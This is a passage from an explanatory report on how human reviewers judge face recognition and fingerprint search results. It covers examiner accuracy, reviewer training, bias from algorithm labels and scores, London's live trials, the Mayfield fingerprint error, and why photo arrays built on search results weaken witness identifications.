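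Some of the difficulty came from ageing, because the two pictures of an adult were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain why people so often picked somebody from a list that did not include the applicant. In an earlier study by other researchers, who put together lists of ten faces by hand, errors averaged 30%. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds closer look-alikes than people can find in a small one. This fits with another result, that participants were a little more accurate on non-white applicants than on white ones, the opposite of what similar studies had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software had more white faces to search for look-alikes. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

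Progress since 2015 has mostly been in the software. The algorithm in the study put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots, well short of the best algorithms today. A better algorithm helps the reviewer because it is more likely to list the right person when that person is in the gallery, but it doesn't make the other candidates look less like the probe. Edakoth and colleagues cite research suggesting that newer algorithms can make human review harder.

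People's accuracy also depends on how often the right answer is "same". The passport experiment used a 50% rate for convenience, but real passport fraud is rare, and White and colleagues cite one estimate of one application in 400. People tend to miss things they rarely see. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a 2021 study, found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare. False matches may also be rare for an officer handling live alerts, since nearly all the alerts may be correct, as they were in London. Laboratory tests in which half or most of the pairs are mismatches could therefore overstate how well people catch false alerts on the street.

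### Examiners and super-recognisers

The seven examiners in the passport study were too few to settle much, but larger studies have found the same advantage. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 20 very hard pairs of faces to 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces slowly and may testify in court. They also tested several other groups, including students and 13 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The specialists had three months and could use their own tools, while the students did the test in one sitting, so part of the students' disadvantage may have been due to time and motivation.

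The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a person rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Towler and colleagues used the same measure on a proficiency test that European forensic laboratories take, and also gave the eight-face lists to seven super-recognisers. The first column of the table shows medians, and the other columns show averages.

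| | 20 hard pairs (AUC) | Proficiency test (AUC) | Eight-face lists (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | – | – |
| Untrained people | 0.68 | 0.76 | 46–48% |
| Laboratory teams | – | 0.97 | – |

The difference between examiners and super-recognisers was not statistically significant in any of the three tests. The untrained people in the proficiency test included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Later studies found the advantage in other conditions. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed controls when one of the two faces wore a mask. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026)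 drew on the whole Berlin police force, about 18,000 officers, and found that its super-recognisers were better as a group at picking a face from many in authentic police material.

Individual accuracy varies widely around these averages. Phillips and colleagues found at least one examiner and at least one super-recogniser who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. Job title is therefore a fair guide to a group's accuracy but a poor guide to any one person's.

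Examiners and super-recognisers also make different kinds of mistakes, which matters more for wrongful arrests than their overall accuracy does. In nearly a third of their errors on the proficiency test, super-recognisers confidently said that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. They answered "inconclusive" about 9% of the time, often on the pairs that misled super-recognisers, who almost never gave that answer. The super-recognisers leaned strongly towards "same" (a criterion of −1.08), while the examiners leaned little either way (a criterion close to zero). The police super-recognisers leaned further towards "same" than the civilian ones, so police work had evidently not made them cautious. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at high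 confidence, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more.

This caution makes examiners slow. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs of the proficiency test, or roughly 26 minutes a pair, against 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. In another test, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for only two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already ahead at two seconds. An examiner's accuracy on a still from a burglary is therefore weak evidence of how well they would judge a live alert while the person walks away.

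### Short courses do not make examiners

Most agencies have concluded that reviewers need training. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) looked at eleven courses that police, passport and border agencies use. All of them taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison of faces. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult.

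The researchers then tested four of the courses, measuring accuracy before and after and comparing trainees with people who took unrelated or ineffective training. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course did not improve accuracy among 204 staff of an Australian government agency, on either sharp or poor images. The results were 5 to 14 times more likely if the half-day course had no effect than if it worked, yet 93% of those trainees believed they had improved.

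A three-day course for British police did a little better. The 32 trainees improved on a standard test with clean photographs, reaching 93%. They did not improve on the test closest to their work, which paired images such as mugshots with stills from security cameras. They scored 72% on it after the course, and untrained students scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that low-quality images may not hold enough detail for a feature-by-feature comparison to help. If so, the training may do little for reviewers who work mainly with such images. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports similar results from later research, with courses lasting hours or days adding around 6% at best and sometimes nothing.

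Face comparison may still be teachable. Examiners receive longer training, with mentoring from senior colleagues and regular feedback, which may be why they are good at it. Alternatively, people with a talent for faces may seek out the job and stay in it. The studies so far cannot separate the two explanations because they compare existing examiners with other people. Nobody has published a trial that follows recruits through several years of mentoring. Until somebody does, a reviewer's having been trained is weak evidence that they are accurate, since the British police trainees misjudged 28% of the casework pairs the day after their course ended.

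## How much does the machine's answer change what people see and decide?

Reviewers usually know the software's result when they compare two faces. The screen may show a verdict, a score, a place in a ranked list or a note about the candidate's past. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the images the same, to measure how much the information changes people's judgments.

### A verdict beside two faces

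At an automatic passport gate, an officer sees the software's decision on each traveller and can overrule it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) simulated this job in three experiments with 30 students each. The students judged whether each of 210 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". Only 15 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at a border. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the other 20%.

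The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels. They told the second group that most labels were right but some were wrong, so it was important to check each pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore labels: same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
| Told to ignore labels: different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
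| Told to check labels: same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Told to check labels: different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

Students who tried to ignore the labels were still more accurate when the labels were right than when they were wrong. For students who checked the labels, a right label barely improved accuracy on pairs of different people, while a wrong one lowered it by 21 percentage points. These pairs matter most for wrongful arrests, and when they were wrongly labelled as the same person, the students accepted just over half of them as matches.

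In the third experiment, the students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they learned whether each of their answers was correct. Once wrong labels began to appear, accuracy was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on pairs of the same person, and 39 points lower on pairs of different people. This suggests that a good record makes people less likely to catch an error. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so the 39-point difference depends on only 30 answers to such pairs.

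Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran a larger test with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who had misjudged pictures of celebrities. The remaining volunteers compared 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Six pairs showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The other volunteers saw labels without knowing that they were right exactly half the time and so carried no information.

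| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A "same person" label therefore led to about six more wrong acceptances in every 100 pairs of different people. The effect was modest, because most volunteers who would have rejected a false match without the label still rejected it. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the label also helped volunteers accept true matches.

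Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. That should make people worse at telling faces apart, which would lower d'. Howard and colleagues found no significant drop in d' and concluded that the labels changed the volunteers' criterion instead. The labels could also have slightly reduced sensitivity, since d' was somewhat lower with a "same person" label and the confidence intervals are wide.

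Half of the labelled groups believed that a computer had made the decisions, and half believed that a person had. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised wrong acceptances by 8.7 points when the label supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. The effect was similar even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than distrusted a computer's (8%). The distortion therefore seems to come from knowing another answer, whether a person or a machine gave it. A reviewer who hears a colleague's answer first may be no more independent than one who sees the software's.

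Labels, like the stories told to the polygraph examiners, seem to matter more when the evidence is unclear. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a follow-up with the same kind of task, found larger shifts towards the label when the faces were masked.

### When the system contradicts a first impression

The experiments so far compare groups or averages, so they cannot show whether a particular person changed their mind. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher asked 129 Americans to judge each pair of faces twice, before and after seeing a simulated system's verdict. The participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answer to 78.9% on the second.

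The advice did far more good than harm, with participants switching from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times and from right to wrong 138 times. This was mostly because the system was seldom wrong, and only slightly because participants could tell good advice from bad. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that, when the system contradicted their first answer, participants switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong.

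Participants were less likely to adopt the system's errors when they were confident in their own answers. On the pairs that the system got wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had only been guessing, but 6.7% if they had been certain. Time pressure made people change their answers more often, on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. It did not significantly increase the number of system errors they adopted, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to show whether time pressure has this effect.

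In this experiment, the photographs left the screen before the system's answer appeared, so the answer could only change what people decided. Some apparent changes in perception in other experiments may have the same explanation, in that people were unsure what they had seen and accepted the system's answer.

### The top of the list

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports the most realistic experiment on this subject, which studied how a search system's output affects fingerprint examiners. All 23 examiners did casework and were qualified to testify in court. They worked through a remote-access system, which let the researchers slip altered candidate lists into their normal workload without the examiners knowing. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror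 and Wertheim, 2011) describes the method more fully.

The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality and paired each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints. They left the matching print out of most lists, because most real searches find no match. In the other lists, they put it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. In further experiments, they raised or lowered the scores beside the prints.

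A print's position on the list affected the examiners' mistakes, but its score did not. When the right print was on the list, its position influenced whether examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they identified the wrong print, it tended to come from the top of the list, even when the right one was further down.

The effect may have causes other than trust in the machine. Dror and Wertheim cite research showing that people favour the first of several options even when the order is random, and an examiner may also tire by the twentieth print. Whatever the cause, in casework a system that sorts by similarity puts the closest lookalike where examiners are most likely to make a false identification.

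Dror and Wertheim also explain why bias often doesn't change the final decision. A ranking may sway an examiner slightly, but it changes the decision only if the evidence was already close to the examiner's cut-off, so it may turn a doubtful mismatch into a match but not an obvious one. The experiment used fairly poor marks, so it measured the effect where it was likely to be largest.

### A random score and a random past

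Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores using faces. They recruited 156 American adults online and excluded seven who had guessed the study's purpose, leaving 149. Participants saw a real surveillance picture of a man described as an armed robber, next to pictures of three men whom face recognition had supposedly picked out. The researchers had found the three with a reverse image search, and presumably none was the man in the surveillance picture.

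Each candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or "none of them".

In a second task, about a different robbery, each candidate came with a random biographical detail instead of a score. One was on parole after convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

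| Random detail | Average resemblance | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores shifted the ratings by a full point from the highest score to the lowest but hardly affected whom people identified. The percentages in the last column cover only participants who picked somebody, 110 in the score task and 84 in the biography task. With 110 choices, the true share going to the highest-scoring man could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect on identifications.

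The effect on ratings is also less certain than it looks, because the score of 98 always belonged to the first man on the page, 90 to the second and 84 to the third. Position alone could have produced the pattern, as it did among the fingerprint examiners, who were not influenced by scores. Even if the scores were responsible, participants may have treated the program's 98 as evidence of resemblance when they gave their rating, without the two faces looking any more alike to them.

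Biographies had the opposite pattern, clearly affecting identifications but having a weaker effect on ratings. The man with similar past crimes received 43 of the 84 identifications, compared with 28 in an even split. The overall effect on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but participants rated the man with similar past crimes significantly higher than the Coast Guard man.

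Twenty-two people identified the candidate who was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the prison sentence but missed its date. Attention was certainly poor. When asked at the end which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else, but kept them rather than choose a new exclusion rule after seeing the data. They point out that inattention usually weakens an effect. It also makes it hard to know how many people took in the scores at all.

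The experiment does not show that biographies sway people more than scores do, because all the men in the score task were White and all the men in the biography task were Black. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to match, so participants may have been more open to suggestion in the biography task.

A convicted robber is more likely than a coastguard to have committed a robbery, which might seem to justify the participants' judgments, but the investigator can weigh that likelihood separately. A criminal record is also a poor guide in a gallery of arrest photographs, where many of the wrong candidates have records too.

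### Do scores mislead, or do they help?

A study that imitated police software more closely found no clear effect of similarity scores. The system used by Italian police always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, from a database of more than 10 million images. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of its screen to test 180 people with no expertise. Each participant studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in ten lists of 50 candidates. Half the lists did not include it. Some participants saw no percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them.

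Across the whole experiment, showing percentage scores made no significant difference to accuracy. The scores may have reduced accuracy when the faces appeared one at a time. On lists without the right person, participants picked somebody 24% of the time without scores, 44% with scores, and 52% with scores they were told to ignore. When many faces appeared together, the figures were 31%, 30% and 22%. With only 20 people in each of nine groups, this difference between layouts was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study is therefore evidence against a large, general effect of scores, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

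A reviewer can also see from a score how close the call was, which a bare verdict doesn't show. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners the output of a real system. It was right about all 160 pairs of faces in the test, 16 of which showed different people. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again with the system's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

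Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "same", which made them more likely to miss an impostor. They also adjusted their confidence about equally for every pair, including those that were difficult for the system. Participants who saw scores appropriately adjusted their confidence less when the score was near the threshold.

Participants leaned towards "same" even in judgments they made before seeing the system's answer for that pair. A long run of "match" verdicts had apparently changed what they expected. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because they took part in consecutive studies and the researchers did not randomly assign people to groups.

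Together with the Italian results, this means the evidence does not show that scores are harmful in general. A score that participants understood, with a clearly marked threshold, made them more discriminating about a system that was always right. Scores have helped less when the system makes mistakes. In one of the three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), adding a similarity percentage to the verdict raised overall accuracy by 1.13 points. The gain came entirely from pairs on which the system was right. When the system was wrong, participants followed its advice at least as often as they did without the percentage.

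### Why the team does worse than the machine

Software and people make different mistakes, so together they ought to do better than either alone. Signal detection theory even gives a ceiling. If their errors are independent, and each piece of evidence gets the weight it deserves, then

best team d' = √(software d'² + human d'²)

If the software has a d' of 2.93, it is right about 93% of the time. If the person has a d' of 1.39, as the volunteers without labels in Maryland did, the best possible combination of the two has a d' of 3.24 and is right about 95% of the time. The gain is only about two percentage points because the person is so much less accurate than the software, and it is smaller still if the same faces are difficult for both.

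Real teams fall well short of this. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments with participants recruited online in Britain. They argued that the systems in earlier tests were unrealistic because they made too many errors and made them on random pairs of faces. In most of their experiments, they placed the simulated system's errors on the pairs that were hardest for a real algorithm. They also measured how well each participant did without help.

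Participants were considerably more accurate with help from a system that was more than 90% accurate, but their average never reached what the system achieved alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its wrong ones, even in an experiment where the researchers put the errors on pairs that more than 89% of people get right unaided.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed these results by comparing them with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their answers. Mueller and colleagues report that the participants' performance resembled that of some of the least efficient models.

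Ignorance of the system's quality explains little of this. In Mueller's study, the system made no mistakes and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests, yet none of them scored 100%. Their general trust in AI did not predict how well they used the system. In Kokje's first experiment, the system was about 93% accurate, but the researchers described it in turn as 95% accurate, 70% accurate and of unknown accuracy. The description made no significant difference to participants' performance.

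With the system's help, between 30 and 40 of Kokje's 94 participants scored higher than the system did in a given block of 48 pairs. But 30 of them also scored higher in the block where they had no help, so the help explains little of their success.

These results complicate the idea of automation bias, because the same people trust the software too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. Overall, they would have scored higher by following its answers, which seems to be a reason to remove the reviewer altogether.

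That conclusion does not follow for police searches, because a wrongful arrest may be much worse than a missed lead. A police reviewer mostly has a veto, which can only reduce the number of false matches that reach an investigator. In the Maryland figures, reviewers who saw a "same person" label still rejected 75% of the pairs that showed different people, though they also rejected 28% of the true matches. That tradeoff may be worthwhile even if it lowers the team's overall score. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that the reviewer will catch as many errors with the answer on the screen as without it.

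### London's live trials

Evidence from real police work is scarcer and older. London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition between 2016 and 2019, and Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the last six of the ten trials. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) covers 42 alerts. Operators judged 26 of them credible and rejected 16. Officers stopped 22 of the 26 people and lost the other four in the crowd. Identity checks showed that eight of the 22 had been correctly matched and 14 had not.

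The operators improved on the software, but not by enough. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were false, they still accepted 14 of the 30 false alerts with a known or presumed outcome, or nearly half. In the laboratory test by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers who saw sharp photographs and no verdict accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches.

Fussey and Murray described officers as presuming they should intervene once the system had raised an alert. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) argued in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* that alerts shaped whom officers regarded as suspicious, though officers' discretion also shaped how the technology worked. They drew on fieldwork in London and South Wales. Deference is thus a plausible reason for the 14 wrong stops, but so are poor images and haste, and no comparison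 group judged the same faces without an alert.

The trials provide little evidence about how often London's system is wrong today. An operator who had accepted every alert that POST counted in 2024–25 would have been right 99.5% of the time, so deference now leads to far fewer wrongful stops. But the figures do not show how well operators would spot the rare false alert. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment gives some reason for concern, because students did worst on wrong labels after a long run of right ones.

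### From volunteers to professionals

Nearly all the experiments on faces used students or people recruited online, who had no training and nothing at stake. Many real users also lack training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. White and colleagues' tests of passport staff showed that daily practice does not guarantee an advantage either.

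Skill at recognising faces may not protect people from suggestion. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos that imitated security footage, and then a face. Before some of the decisions, participants read a statement, attributed to a super-recogniser, that the face did or did not match the person in the video. A true statement that the face matched made them more accurate, faster and more confident. Participants with better face recognition were no less affected. But only one of the 195 scored highly enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about people with the highest ability.

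Professional experience does not make people immune either. In an early experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints when they believed the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In another, irrelevant information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students about equally at a mock crime scene.

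Other differences could make professionals either better or worse than volunteers. Forensic examiners work slowly and cautiously, which should help. Officials who know what a mistake can cost may also take more care, as Mueller and colleagues suggest. On the other hand, a passport officer may have to watch up to seven gates at once. Using a system may also increase trust in it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that untrained volunteers trusted automation more after using a simulated face recognition system. The volunteers who did best with its help had usually been good at matching faces without it.

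The effect has appeared in students, paid volunteers and working fingerprint examiners, so its direction probably carries over to police reviewers, but its size cannot be inferred in the same way. The six extra wrong acceptances per 100 in Maryland came from labels that were right only half the time, and a reviewer with a better system and a worse photograph might defer much more. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one on fingerprints, with altered results hidden in the daily work of police face reviewers. In late 2025, Hua and colleagues were still calling for tests on experienced users.

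## How does a first match shape the evidence gathered after it?

When a reviewer fails to catch a wrong match, the police have a name to investigate. They may look up that person's record, show the person's photograph to a witness and ask a colleague to check the comparison. Some of these steps can expose the mistake, but others tend to repeat it and can make one error look like a full case.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

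In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital picture of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven points in the print where a ridge ends or splits in two, and searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. The software returned 20 candidates. The man who had left the print, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the databases, so all 20 were wrong.

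One of the 20 was Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General found that as many as ten points in the Madrid print matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, with the same number of ridges between them. The inspectors knew of no earlier case in which prints from different people had been shown to share more than eight or nine such points.

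The resemblance was partly a product of the search. A fingerprint search, like a face search, picks out the strangers most likely to confuse an examiner, whereas an innocent suspect found through phone records will almost never have prints this close to the culprit's. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications told the inspectors that all but one of the 25 to 30 he had seen came from computer searches. His account fits this explanation, but it doesn't give an error rate because he did not say how many correct identifications came from searches.

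Resemblance explains the first ten of the 15 points the examiner eventually charted. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, and each change made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that his original reading had been right for four of the five. The examiner also marked five features that do not exist on Daoud's finger, all in places where the Madrid print was blurred or ambiguous.

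The inspectors called this circular reasoning. The examiner used Mayfield's print to decide what the unclear parts of the Madrid print showed, and then counted the agreement as evidence that the Madrid print was Mayfield's. He could probably have found a few extra points for any candidate whose print already matched on ten, so the extra points had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have added almost nothing to the evidence for a match.

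The FBI examiners discounted differences between the prints. The whole upper left of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, but they attributed it to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap. Yet the head of the unit found a pair of tiny dots between two ridges "very persuasive", even though the dots appeared in one of Mayfield's known prints but not in another taken from the same finger on the same day.

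### The colleagues who agreed

A second examiner verified the match, and the unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The second examiner knew the first one's verdict, as FBI procedure then allowed. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened after the error thought this knowledge had tainted the check.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find compelling evidence of that. The second examiner declined an interview and had left no record of his reasoning. The inspectors also gave weight to the fact that a court-appointed outside expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake.

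That is a good argument against workplace pressure as the main cause, but a weaker one against the effect of knowing an answer, because the outside expert knew it too. He later said that eight matching points had moved him towards agreeing with the FBI. In the Maryland face-matching experiment, volunteers with no relationship to the source of a label still leaned towards it. But the Spanish police also knew the FBI's conclusion and rejected it.

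The Spanish laboratory reported its negative result on 13 April. Two days later, before learning the reasons for that result, the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in the match. By then the FBI had been watching Mayfield around the clock. It had learned that he was a Muslim, had contacts with suspected terrorists and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but it had found nothing that linked him to the bombings.

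The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they matched the print to him, although accounts of the case often treat it as the source of the error. The FBI looked into his background only because of the match, and the examiners knew his religion by the time the Spanish result arrived. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had belonged to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine advertisements. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's background probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, but that the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

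The FBI's affidavits also made the match seem stronger to the court than the evidence supported. After an FBI examiner flew to Madrid to explain the match, the Spanish police agreed to look at the prints again. The affidavits described that meeting so ambiguously that the judge apparently thought the Spanish had accepted the identification. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the Spanish police identified Daoud, according to a later review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

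Several panel members blamed too much faith in the search software. The inspectors were not persuaded, because the examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match, and the software had given him 20 names, not one. I think the inspectors were right. The software contributed to the error by returning an extraordinarily similar print from the wrong person, but the Mayfield case is strong evidence of confirmation bias and only weak evidence of automation bias.

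### Old prints with a new story

A single case cannot show how often examiners' judgments are influenced in this way. Two small experiments tested for this effect by giving examiners prints from their own past cases without telling them where the prints came from.

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) showed five examiners prints that they had once declared a match, but presented them as the prints from the Mayfield error. The Psychologist reports that only one examiner still called them a match, while three said they did not match and one could not decide.

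That story was extreme, so Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used more ordinary ones. Six examiners each rejudged eight pairs of prints, four that they had called matches and four non-matches. Half the pairs came with a note, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed four of their 24 judgments on pairs with a note, which is the source of the widely quoted 17%. They also changed two of 24 on pairs without one, and a difference of two judgments could easily be chance.

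The direction of the changes matters for wrongful arrests. In all four changes that followed a note, the note had suggested innocence and the examiner withdrew an earlier match. None of the 12 notes that suggested guilt turned a non-match into a match. The one non-match that did become a match had no note. Examiners seem to require more evidence to declare a match than to withdraw one.

So the 17% shows that experts can contradict themselves, especially on difficult prints, but not that hearing about a confession makes them produce false matches. The experiment offered only 12 chances to observe such an error, so the true rate could still be as high as one in five. The experiment also did not reproduce what happened to Mayfield, where the misleading information was in the candidate's own fingerprint, which examiners had to look at to make the comparison.

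### What makes a second piece of evidence independent

Investigators are supposed to guard against wrong matches by finding more evidence. Each new piece should change the odds that the suspect is guilty:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The denominator of that ratio is the chance of getting the evidence if the suspect is innocent. After a search, it must be the chance for an innocent person whom the software has already picked. If being picked doesn't change that chance, the evidence is independent of the match, and the investigator can use the same ratio as for any other suspect. If being picked raises the chance, the usual ratio is too high.

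A payment record is independent in this sense because looking like the thief does not make an innocent man more likely to have bought something in the shop. Evidence in a suspect's favour can be independent in the same way. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a face search, but Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* recounts that he had a money-transfer receipt that placed him thirty miles away.

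Whether evidence is independent of a face search depends on how the police obtained it as well as on what kind of evidence it is. In Detroit, a teacher whose phone had been smashed told police that a former student named Terry had done it. After a face search pointed to a man named Michael Oliver, the police dropped the lead about Terry and showed the teacher Oliver's photograph, and the teacher identified him. That identification was not independent of the search, although the teacher's original statement was.

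### Photo arrays built on a search result

In a photo array, police show a witness the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", usually five people they know to be innocent. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) was written in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for a carjacking after a face search and a photo array. It argues in five steps that a witness's pick often isn't the second identification it appears to be.

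1. A face search selects people who look like the culprit.
2. If the match is wrong, the suspect is therefore an innocent person who looks like the culprit.
3. The police choose fillers who look like the suspect. Each filler's resemblance to the culprit is only second-hand, so it is usually weaker than the suspect's.
4. A witness tends to pick the face that is closest to their memory of the culprit.
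5. The witness will therefore tend to pick the innocent suspect, because of the same resemblance that misled the software.

The second step may not hold, because the software matches an image, and a dark or blurred image may resemble people who look nothing like the culprit. A very poor probe image could therefore produce a worthless match but a fairer photo array, since the suspect would not stand out to a witness who had seen the culprit in person. Software and people also disagree about which strangers look alike, although they seem to agree more about the closest lookalikes.

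The third step depends on how police choose the fillers. Some forces may choose people who fit the witness's description of the culprit, which would make the suspect stand out a little less. If the fillers came from the same candidate list as the suspect, all six faces would resemble the probe and the suspect would stand out much less.

The lineup study by Argueta and colleagues supports the last two steps because witnesses made more errors when the innocent "suspect" came from a larger gallery, which contains closer lookalikes.

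### How much a pick is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspect has a 20% chance of being the culprit before the array (odds of 1 to 4), and that a witness picks a guilty suspect half the time. In an ordinary array, where detectives found the suspect by means unrelated to his looks, a witness picks an innocent suspect 8% of the time. In an array built on a search result, that rate rises to 35% because the innocent suspect resembles the culprit.

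| | Ordinary array | Array built on a search |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks a guilty suspect | 50% | 50% |
| Witness picks an innocent suspect | 8% | 35% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pick | 6.25 | 1.43 |
| Chance that a picked suspect is guilty | 61% | 26% |

In 100 such cases, 20 suspects are guilty and 80 are innocent. Witnesses pick ten of the guilty suspects in either kind of array, but they pick about six of the innocent ones in ordinary arrays and 28 in arrays built on a search. An investigator who treats the second kind of array like the first will think a suspect picked by a witness is probably guilty when he is probably innocent.

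More witnesses would not fix this. If two witnesses err independently and both pick the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 91% with an ordinary array but only 34% with an array built on a search. Even 34% is too high, because an innocent man picked by one witness probably looks unusually like the culprit, which makes the next witness more likely than average to pick him too.

The figures also depend on how good the search was. If the match already had a 90% chance of being right, a witness's pick from an ordinary array would raise that to 98%, and a pick from an array built on the search would raise it to 93%. The suspect is probably guilty either way, but with the array built on the search, nearly all the confidence comes from the search, and the witness adds only about three percentage points.

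### A witness can still say no

Witnesses do not have to pick anyone, however. A witness who remembers the culprit well may notice that the lookalike's nose is wrong, or recall a detail that the camera missed. The hypothetical witness above rejects the innocent lookalike 65% of the time. A rejection is useful evidence, though it too is weaker than usual. It lowers the probability of guilt from 20% to 16%, whereas a rejection in an ordinary array would lower it to 12%.

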